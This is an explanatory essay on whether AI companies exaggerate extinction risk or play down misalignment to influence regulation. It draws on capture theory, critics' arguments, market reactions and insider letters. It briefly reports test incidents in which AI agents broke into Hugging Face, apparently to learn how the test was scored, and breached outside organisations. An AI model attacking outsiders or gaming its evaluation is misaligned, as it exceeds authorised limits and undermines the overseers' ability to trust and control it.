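# Do AI Companies Exaggerate or Downplay the Dangers of Their Technology to Shape Regulation?

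## Regulatory capture and the kinds of AI risk in dispute

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have warned in public that their technology could kill all or nearly all humans (extinction risk). They continue to build it while lobbying governments over how it will be regulated. Critics interpret this in opposite ways. Some say the companies overstate extinction risk to win rules that smaller rivals cannot meet (the inflation account). Others say the companies try to escape oversight by understating misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims its developer did not intend (the downplaying account). A plainer reading, the sincerity account, is that the leaders of these firms say roughly what they believe and build anyway, often because they expect somebody else to build it if they stop.

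The best-known warning is a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It lists extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a risk the whole world should work to reduce. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, along with several hundred others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks made the current systems possible. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia did not sign. The sentence gives no cause or date for the extinction and no specific remedy, so people who disagree about much else in AI policy could sign it.

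Six firms matter most in the dispute. Five develop AI models, and the sixth, Nvidia, sells the chips on which much of the industry trains them, so it gains from having more buyers of every size. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and presents itself as the safety-minded laboratory. Its chief executive, Amodei, has since called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes the Gemini models, and Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok. Meta has released many of its models as open-weight, meaning that anyone may download and run the trained parameters.

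### Entry-barrier capture and corrosive capture

Both suspicions come from an argument about ordinary industries. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. His reasoning starts from the government's power to coerce, which companies lack. An industry with political influence could seek a subsidy, but a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, while a limit on entry keeps the gains with existing firms. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. One of his cases was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed in any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. Carrigan and Coglianese,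 in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now identify Stigler with the idea.

Four decades later, Carpenter and Moss (2014) defined capture more narrowly in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Because this definition requires intent, it sets a demanding standard of proof. Showing that a firm profits from a rule is not enough, since the profit may be a by-product of a rule that serves the public.

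Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two kinds of capture. In entry-barrier capture, which was Stigler's main concern, established firms obtain rules that keep competitors out. In corrosive capture, firms weaken, delay or prevent rules that would bind them, so a possible sign of it is a weak or missing rule. Their examples include rulings from the 1990s and early 2000s in which two federal agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks and federal thrifts. This is known as preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter.

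People who believe AI companies inflate the dangers are alleging entry-barrier capture, and people who believe the companies downplay them are alleging corrosive capture. The two allegations would contradict each other only if they concerned the same statement by the same firm about the same danger. A single statute can show traces of both. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that large technology companies convert public fears into "private moats", and offers California's 2018 privacy law as an example. A wealthy property developer had funded a ballot initiative with strong privacy protections. Legislators feared that voters would approve it and hurried through their own statute, using some language from lobbyists and industry insiders that softened the requirements. The statute still imposed compliance costs on everyone, which large firms could absorb more easily than small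 ones. The softening looks like corrosive capture, and the uneven cost looks like an entry barrier. However, Dickinson opposes most technology-specific legislation, and the uneven cost does not by itself prove that anyone sought it.

Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* (2014), judge that corrosive capture is probably the more common kind today. They observe that regulators covering a single industry have become rarer, while health, safety and environmental rules have spread. Firms now spend more effort fighting regulation than trying to expand it. This only mildly supports the downplaying account, because a law on frontier AI would single out one small industry, much as the rules Stigler studied did.

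Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter divide into weak and strong. A rule is worth having if its benefits exceed its costs by at least some cutoff amount. Capture is weak if the rule still meets that cutoff after subtracting the loss that capture inflicts, and strong if it does not. Only strong capture justifies scrapping the rule or replacing it outright.

Applied to AI, this arithmetic makes it hard to settle the capture question before the risk question. If AI might kill everyone and a rule would make that less likely, B is enormous, and the rule may still be worth having even if it also gives OpenAI or Anthropic a larger share of the market. The same C is enough to make the rule not worth having if the danger is mostly exaggerated.

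### Bootleggers, Baptists and rivals' costs

Sincere campaigners and profiteers often want the same law. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) illustrates this with Sunday closing laws, which shut bars and liquor stores for the day. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they remove legal competition on Sundays. Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, drew the idea from reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s. He met industry representatives who did not oppose the costly rules he hoped to trim, and a few who feared he would succeed.

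In Yandle's example, the Baptist and the bootlegger are different people. An AI company may employ both, and one executive may be both, worrying about extinction while also noticing that a licensing rule would be hard on start-ups. Proof that a company would benefit from a rule therefore doesn't show that its warnings are insincere. Even if the warnings are sincere, the rule may still serve commercial interests, because the bootlegger profits whether or not the Baptist is sincere.

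Firms often profit from regulation indirectly. A firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. In Stigler's trucking example, the railroads bore almost none of the cost. Long-distance trucks had begun to take freight from them by 1930, and the railroads fought back partly through state limits on truck size and weight. Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Stigler found that, across the states, limits were looser where rail hauls were long and trucks posed less of a threat. Limits were also looser where roads were better, as they would be if the aim were to protect the roads.

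A regulatory moat is a lasting advantage that a firm gains from a rule its rivals cannot afford or cannot meet. A moat can arise without anyone planning it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a summary of work by the economist Sam Peltzman, gives two examples. The US Food and Drug Administration requires proof that new drugs are safe and effective, and large companies can bear the cost of that proof far better than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out of the market. Both sets of rules may still do more good than harm overall.

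The same thing could happen gradually in AI. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers laws that apply to any model above a fixed technical threshold. Because AI advances quickly, a threshold that covers only the most advanced models this year will later cover many more, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Ball would rather regulate the large developers as companies than regulate individual models.

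Firms may also come to defend a rule after they have paid to comply with it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi wrote in 1992 that large firms no longer pressed for changes to federal workplace limits on cotton dust once they had complied with them, and presumed they valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss, who quote him, object that inertia or broad public support for the limits would explain the firms' silence just as well. The motives of any AI company that endorses a safety rule it already meets are ambiguous in the same way.

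### Extinction risk, misalignment and misuse

Arguments about whether companies exaggerate "the danger" easily go wrong because there are several dangers. Extinction is an outcome, while misalignment and misuse are possible causes of it, though most of the harm either could do falls far short of extinction.

Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI system. For example, a criminal might use a model to write code for a cyberattack. Extinction might begin in a similar way, if a group used a model to design a pathogen that spread everywhere and killed nearly everyone. No such attack has happened. Writers who prefer the broader term "existential risk" also count outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI systems.

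The kind of behaviour that worries misalignment researchers has already appeared, on a much smaller scale. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack, and judged that its main purpose was to find out how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The developers had asked for hacking in these tests, but not for attacks on outsiders.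 Anthropic's tests were also misconfigured, which makes it harder to say how far the models were at fault.

Whether a rule targets misuse or misalignment affects who bears its burden. If the concern is misuse by customers, the natural remedies are identity checks, monitoring of use, and limits on open-weight release. These remedies most burden developers of open-weight models because, as Ball notes, those developers often cannot monitor use, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. If the concern is the system itself, the natural remedy is an outside inspector with access to the developer's own tests and training. A company that talks at length about terrorists and says little about misalignment in its own model is emphasizing, intentionally or not, the danger whose remedies would probably burden it less.

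Official testing in the United States has a similar slant. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system in which AI laboratories would report warning signs to the government. It separates findings about cyber, biological and chemical capabilities from signs that a model is avoiding oversight or copying itself elsewhere, and both from alignment failures. Mehta observes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body for AI, concentrates on the cyber, biological and chemical risks. These are mostly misuse risks, so a developer could do well on the tests and still know little about how its model behaves when it isn't being monitored.

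When a risk is expected to arise matters as much as what causes it. Outsiders can test claims about the models now on sale, at least if the developer gives them access, but claims about the models of 2030 are forecasts. The extinction warnings are mostly forecasts, so they are hard to refute but also easy to distrust. The incidents of 2026 concern systems that already exist. The gap between current and future risks is also shorter than it sounds. Ball estimated in 2025 that a capability available only at high cost would become roughly ten times cheaper within about a year, putting it within reach of many more people.

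A company can tell legislators that a later model may end civilisation while telling customers that its current model is the safest it has made. Both statements could be true, and both could also serve the company. The warning could frighten legislators into passing rules that start-ups cannot meet, and the reassurance could keep inspectors away from a product that is already earning money.

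## The case that firms inflate extinction risk to win protective rules

On this account, firms can win protective rules without a secret plan. The head of a leading AI company warns that the technology could kill everyone, and legislators feel they must act. Few of them know how to train a large model, so they consult the people who do, who recommend outside testers they already work with and sometimes bring a draft bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic pitches Congress on when Washington could block a frontier AI model* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Anthropic was privately circulating its own bill in Congress by October 2026. Rules made this way call for audits, security staff and paperwork. Much of this costs the same regardless of a company's size, so large firms can afford it while smaller ones fall behind or never start.

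The same compliance costs would burden a small firm more than a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of audits and testing costs $20 million. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* (2026), so the bill would be about 0.06 per cent of that revenue. For a start-up with $50 million in revenue, it would be 40 per cent. If the rules also required developers to monitor use, open-weight developers would struggle to comply whatever their revenue.

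Alarm about extinction may not lead the public to demand rules. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, but that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. An executive who only wanted voters to demand regulation would do better to talk about unemployment. But legislators may respond even when the public does not. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives, and within days Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency for AI.

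### Who has made the charge

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made this argument in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", which describes how some people support a regulation because they profit from it and others because they think it is right. Andreessen's bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government shielded them from start-up and open-source competition.

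Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of the online teaching company Coursera, began writing against exaggerated fears of AI that same autumn. His fullest list of motives for spreading such fears is in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter from the time of SB 1047, California's failed AI safety bill of 2024. He writes that companies that train large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including open-weight developers. He adds that fear also impresses investors, easily attracts attention and lets a firm present its own product as the safe one.

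Ng also describes how claims about AI's dangers could escalate without anyone lying. Someone makes a mild remark, gets praised for it and makes a stronger one next time. The person then feels bound to stay consistent with what they said in public. If this has happened at the AI companies, their leaders may now sincerely believe an inflated estimate, and their private messages would show no deceit. Ng concedes that individual motives are hard to guess and says he would rather argue about what a policy does.

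In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. The quarrel seems to have begun with Anthropic's support for a California transparency law, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack perplexing. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone.

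The charge that AI companies inflate extinction risk to win protective rules spread in the autumn of 2026, after Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He wanted each frontier developer to host embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with access like an employee's, and he wanted the US government to help rival companies coordinate. Sacks challenged him the next day, as discussed below. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that Anthropic has a commercial motive, because it needs the industry to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

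Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator, points out in his Townhall column that audits are a fixed cost, while product liability grows with the harm a product does. Liability would therefore fall hardest on the companies with the most powerful and most widely used models. Erickson noted that Amodei had asked for audits but had not mentioned liability. He thought Meta had the most to lose, since its open models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. Erickson discloses that Claude wrote nearly all of the column after he asked it to connect the parts of his argument. Its success in doing so adds little to the case, because a model given the parts of a theory will usually find a way to connect them. Amodei had partly addressed the omission of liability by November. In his second essay, he argues that regulation should not exempt companies from civil liability, according to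 Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in October 2026, makes the longest version of the argument. It allows that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions, but asks who benefits. It argues that burdensome rules would strangle new companies, and that open-source models, which Amodei does not mention, might be the real target. The article also suggests a motive unrelated to newcomers. Frontier developers lose money partly because each must keep outspending the others on training. If they all slowed together, each could spend less without fear that a competitor would overtake it.

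A truce among the leading firms is a different kind of gain from a barrier to entry, but the article doesn't separate the two. A truce would benefit those firms even if no start-up ever tried to enter the market. The article's historical parallel also fits a truce better. In the Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices up, and he limited the plan to firms with at least 50 employees. The article likens that cutoff to the threshold at which a developer counts as "frontier". But a cutoff that exempts small firms normally protects them. It becomes a barrier to entry only if it is low enough to include them, or if they will cross it as they grow.

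In his second essay Amodei denied that he intended to hamper smaller companies, and wrote that the rules Anthropic supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Critics have challenged the threshold for those rules. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) includes the objection that Anthropic's own sample legislation defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 arithmetic operations, when the leading models now take about 10^27. If so, the definition would cover models trained with a hundredth of the computing power of the best. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, makes a complaint that would apply even if the threshold were high. As Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) summarises it, regulation that only the frontier laboratories and their lawyers can handle lets those laboratories write the rules and keep others out.

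Many of the accusers have interests of their own. Andreessen and Sacks are venture capitalists, who make money by funding young companies that rules protecting established firms would hurt. Ng describes himself as strongly in favour of open source. If having something to gain counts against Amodei, it also counts against them, but it doesn't settle whether either side's argument is right.

### The version from the left, and three separate claims

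Critics on the left agree that the companies exaggerate, but many think the aim is to avoid regulation. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, compares the companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, executives of several cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss evidence that might lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to keep asking for more research rather than attack the findings directly. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies are doing something new by flooding the debate with possible future harms. Tobacco companies sowed doubt about a present harm, and even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophes.

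Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events in Brussels. In 2021 the European Commission's list of AI risks did not include the collapse of society. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and moments later praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Some months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law.

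The sequence suggests a strategy, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of it, in November 2022, and a startling new product could have changed what politicians worried about without one. Kayser-Bril also overstates how united AI executives were. He sees duplicity in the March 2023 call for a moratorium on new language models, because Elon Musk and other executives signed it and none of them complied. But Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn too little about the risks from the models of the time.

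Conservative critics accuse the firms of seeking regulation, while Kayser-Bril accuses them of escaping it. They can all quote the same speeches because critics tend to conflate three claims about their purpose.

The moat argument holds that firms warn of extinction to persuade legislators to pass rules that keep rivals out. If this is true, we should expect firms to propose specific rules alongside their warnings and to fight for the features that hurt competitors, such as low thresholds, licences or limits on open-weight release. We should also expect them to resist rules that cost them more than their rivals. Researchers can test these predictions against bills and lobbying records, but mostly not against share prices or opinion surveys.

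Firms could benefit from hyping extinction risk even without a new law, because investors and customers may conclude that a product able to end the world must be worth a great deal. If the warnings are hype, we would expect them to bring in money. We would also expect executives to talk about how powerful their models are, avoid describing how badly the models behave, and warn less once a legislature takes the warnings seriously enough to restrict sales.

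The distraction claim assumes that attention is scarce. If the claim is right, people who hear about extinction should care less about biased decisions, false information or lost jobs, and firms should welcome talk of the distant future while opposing rules about the present. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises.

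Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in 2023 that he thought most signers of the extinction statement were genuinely worried, but that the warning might suit them anyway for two separate reasons. One is distraction, since discussing a hypothetical threat asks less of a company than paying for the harm it is already doing. The other is hype, since "doomsaying is great marketing". Calo pointed out that Sam Altman had signed the statement and had also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if regulation there became too burdensome. That combination is consistent with hype or distraction, but hard to reconcile with the claim that firms want regulation as a moat against competitors, at least for OpenAI in Europe in 2023. A firm seeking that protection would be unlikely to threaten to leave when a government offered it.

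### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested the distraction claim directly, with 10,800 people in all. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Except for a control group that read no headlines, each participant read five headlines with their opening lines, about AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

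The catastrophe headlines slightly raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they also raised the capability rating for present harms by 0.18 points. The third experiment showed a smaller rise of 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing (they had registered 69 in advance across the three studies). Participants generally thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

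One result in the second experiment was consistent with the distraction critics describe. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff for significance. The third experiment, which was larger and meant partly as a replication, showed no drop. The estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a University of Zurich press release about the study, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

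The experiments are good evidence about individuals who read a handful of headlines once, but Kayser-Bril and Calo were mainly complaining about institutions. A survey respondent can give high scores to both bias and extinction, while a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records the complaint that worry about extinction has drawn money and official attention away from existing harms, and that some people on the other side deny any such imbalance. A count of research grants or committee hearings before and after 2023 would be more direct evidence than another survey.

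### Hype and the share price of 30 November 2026

The idea that frightening talk attracts money may reverse cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT caused the rush of investment, and that the investment then caused the alarm, as people saw how fast development was moving. Investors in 2026 also had plainer reasons to buy, such as the growth of Anthropic's revenue, which Business Today puts at 1,200 per cent.

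Anthropic's Nasdaq listing seemed to offer a cleaner test, because its shares were now priced every minute. The company sold stock at $83 on 19 November 2026. On Monday 30 November, Amodei published his second essay. He asked Congress for a law letting the government block dangerous models and for a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer could use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The shares jumped, and Scenari Economici's *Anthropic vola in Borsa chiedendo leggi per frenare l'IA* concluded that the essay had driven the buying. It asked whether there could be a greater paradox than a company whose stock soars because it asks the state to restrain its own industry.

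Reports differ on how big the jump was, probably because they took the price at different hours. The Associated Press reported a 9.9 per cent rise at midday in New York. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO's Federal AI Proposal* (2026) presents its figure as the closing gain, but the article is timestamped 18:27 UTC, about two and a half hours before the market closed. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German market report, gives a close of $106.45, 15.9 per cent above Friday's $91.88. The 15.9 per cent figure is the most likely to be the full day's change.

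It is hard to say how much of that the essay caused. The stock had fallen below its issue price on 24 November and touched $73.85 the next day, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. By Friday's close it had risen 24 per cent from that low, probably before anyone outside the company had read any of the essay. It went on to reach a record $122.18 on 3 December. Other technology shares also rose on the Monday. Security companies did especially well, on an unconfirmed rumour that an AI laboratory had broken a widely used form of encryption, and Anthropic was reportedly preparing an announcement on a related subject.

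Even if the essay did move the price, investors could have liked it for incompatible reasons. Some may have expected the law to keep rivals out. Others may have taken the warnings as a sign of how powerful the next model would be, or decided that a careful company was less likely to cause a ruinous accident. The essay also contained news that should have worried them: Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models. The share price combines all these reactions, so nobody can infer investors' reasons from it.

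Chipmakers offer better evidence than Anthropic. A law that slowed training should reduce their sales, yet Micron's shares rose 7.3 per cent that day and Broadcom's 4.9 per cent. Probably either investors did not expect the law to pass or something else was lifting the whole sector. An analyst testing the moat claim with share prices would need to examine many such announcements, subtract the market's movement each time, and look for falls among the smaller rivals that the proposed rules were supposed to hurt.

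None of this would show motive anyway. Investors' guesses about what a law would do for Anthropic are evidence about the law's effect. Amodei may have hoped for that effect, foreseen it without minding, or not thought about it. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, and investors know no more about Amodei's intentions than anyone else who has read the essay.

### Sacks's challenge to slow down without a law

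Sacks posted his answer to the first essay on 13 September 2026, and Townhall (2026) reproduced it in full. He replied "go ahead" to the proposal that the industry should pace itself. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier by market share, revenue growth and capability, and that they say their lead is widening. If what they see in the laboratory frightens them, he argued, they can slow down today, and he would support them. He said they do not need a licensing system, an antitrust exemption, or evaluators closely tied to Anthropic's own investors and staff to police competitors who are not even at the frontier.

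He also denied that slowing down would be a sacrifice. He argued that a company whose product enabled a major cyberattack would face enormous liability, and that customers already avoid models that act without permission. After the Hugging Face break-in, he said, trading some power for reliability was good business. He concluded that the two companies would earn goodwill for the next conversation about regulation if they slowed down on their own, but that if they did not, everyone would know this was another attempt at regulatory capture.

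The challenge is strong because it calls for action that a chief executive is free to take. No law requires him to train a model that he thinks might be catastrophic.

The usual answer is that a firm that slows down alone may only hand the lead to others. If two companies both fear an accident and only one slows down, it loses customers and influence, and the danger hardly falls because the other company builds the feared model anyway. If both slow down, both are safer and neither falls behind the other. A company can therefore sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep racing until everyone does. Amodei makes this case for binding rules, arguing that a single company that did not comply could endanger the public.

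Some evidence supports the answer. Amodei estimates that a few months at most usually separate the US frontier laboratories from each other, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than 6 to 12 months. The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker* reports that Anthropic at first offered its powerful Mythos models only to people defending computer systems, because of the hacking risk, and that Amodei says the company probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. The duopoly also looked weaker by the end of the autumn. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, and Hot Air cites an index on which a model from the Chinese company Moonshot came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's flagship.

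Sacks tells the two firms that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is to agree with each other not to, and in the same post he tells them to stop pretending that they need relief from antitrust law. But American law is hostile to agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Erickson, who sides with Sacks, says that such a conversation would be a problem under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, unless the government took part. Each company could still slow down on its own, but that brings back the worry about handing over the lead.

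This answer explains why a company won't stop for two years on its own, but it is a poor excuse for refusing a short delay, and Anthropic's behaviour suggests it had some room to slow down. Besides the six-week postponement, the company now bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except in safety research. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei told an interviewer on the day of the listing that Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour and was choosing something more like 90. He also promised that day to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. The full promise, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, has no condition about what competitors do. If Anthropic can keep it, the company needs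 a law less than Amodei suggests, and if not, he should not have made the promise to new shareholders.

Just as a company that slows down alone can lose its lead to a competitor, an American law that slows every American company may give the lead to China. Amodei responds by proposing to combine the law with controls on chip exports and an attempt at agreement with Beijing. A single waiting period of 60 to 90 days would take up only part of a lead of 6 to 12 months, but repeating it for every generation of models might use up the whole lead if the generations came quickly.

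Anthropic slowed a little in November before any law required it, which by Sacks's test should have earned it some goodwill, but some critics gave it none. One post that Hot Air reproduces calls the delay a missed schedule that Anthropic rebranded as moral restraint so that a law could force its competitors to wait for it. That may be true. But if racing ahead and slowing down both show that a firm wants regulatory capture, its pace isn't evidence either way. A firm's stated worry about losing its lead doesn't show whether it wants capture either, because a company seeking protection from competitors would give the same reason for not slowing alone.

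That worry also doesn't explain why Anthropic has to be at the front. Zvi Mowshowitz fears the technology and thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that the company induces others to race by racing itself, when it could set an example on safety from second place. Amodei (2026) concedes part of this in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that his strategy of drawing other companies toward safer practices still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully.

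## The case that firms downplay misalignment to avoid oversight

Some of the AI companies' harshest critics, including Mowshowitz, think the danger is real and perhaps worse than the companies admit. They complain that a firm can talk freely about extinction in general while saying little about the risk that its own model will stop following instructions. That risk is the strongest reason for a government to inspect the firm's training runs or stop them.

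On this account, companies can downplay misalignment without denying anything, by describing it in ways that make strict oversight seem unnecessary, impractical or premature.

### The 2024 letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to TIME. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, which lists risks from deeper inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. Its central claim is that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that specially designed corporate structures will not change this.

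The signers wrote that the companies had acknowledged the risk but withheld details about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work, and how likely the various harms are. The companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. Employees might have disclosed it, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signers was legal.

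They therefore asked the companies for four promises. The companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk. They would set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body. They would let staff raise concerns openly, as long as trade secrets were protected. And they would not retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed.

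The letter shows that well-placed insiders distrusted their employers. It is weaker evidence that any company concealed a particular danger, because it gives no example, though the confidentiality agreements may explain the omission. The signers also came overwhelmingly from one company, and none worked at Anthropic at the time.

The signers' point about incentives holds even if everyone involved has good character. Training a frontier model costs so much that only large investors and cloud-computing companies can pay for it, and they expect a return. A developer that let outsiders delay its products for reasons beyond its legal liability would look like a poor investment, so even cautious managers have a reason to keep the final decision in-house. The signers had also recently seen a special corporate structure fail when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he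 returned within days.

### Why misalignment is harder to admit than misuse

When a criminal uses a model to write malware, most people blame the criminal. The company can promise to screen customers more closely while it keeps selling to everyone else. It may even look good for responsibly guarding something hackers want.

When a model is misaligned, the fault lies with the product rather than with an outsider who misuses it. The victim may be a customer who used it properly, and the developer may not know how to fix it. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, compares AI rules with road safety, where some laws tell people how to drive and others require seatbelts. He argues that some harms come from AI systems themselves, so a government that regulates only their use will miss them. The comparison may understate the difficulty, because carmakers know how to fit a seatbelt,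 but nobody has yet shown a reliable way to keep a very capable model from pursuing aims of its own.

If a company can't fix a misaligned model, it is left with the expensive option of no longer training or using it. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to that pause when the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain from their warnings, according to the agency's report in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. The pause illustrates why a firm might prefer not to discuss misalignment. But it is also some evidence against the claim that firms downplay the problem, since a company determined to hide misalignment would be unlikely to publicize a pause.

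Misalignment differs from misuse in degree. Amodei says Anthropic lost part of its lead by restricting the Mythos models. But limiting who may buy a model still leaves the company free to build the next one.

### The alleged methods

Most of the quotable examples come from Anthropic because its chief executive publishes long essays on policy. This makes the list a little unfair, since companies that write less about misalignment give critics less to criticize. Saying nothing about misalignment could also be a more effective way to downplay it.

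The bluntest charge, that company proposals leave misalignment out, is wrong about Anthropic if taken literally. In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for regulating advanced AI alongside Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for mandatory testing for loss of control, as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research.

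Critics who call the framework weak on misalignment have a better argument about timing. In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has long advocated risk assessments for "commercially released models". Checking for misuse at release makes sense, since most outsiders cannot misuse a model before they have access to it. But a misaligned model can do damage earlier, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did during an internal OpenAI test. A rule that begins at release would miss much of this danger, even if it prominently mentioned loss of control. Amodei's November proposals would close much of this gap. They would require a company to assess the risks before it trains an advanced model or uses one internally, Common Dreams reports.

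A proposal can also list misalignment as a danger but be better suited to addressing misuse. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Politico's account of the bill that Anthropic was circulating in October 2026. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or badly hurt. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

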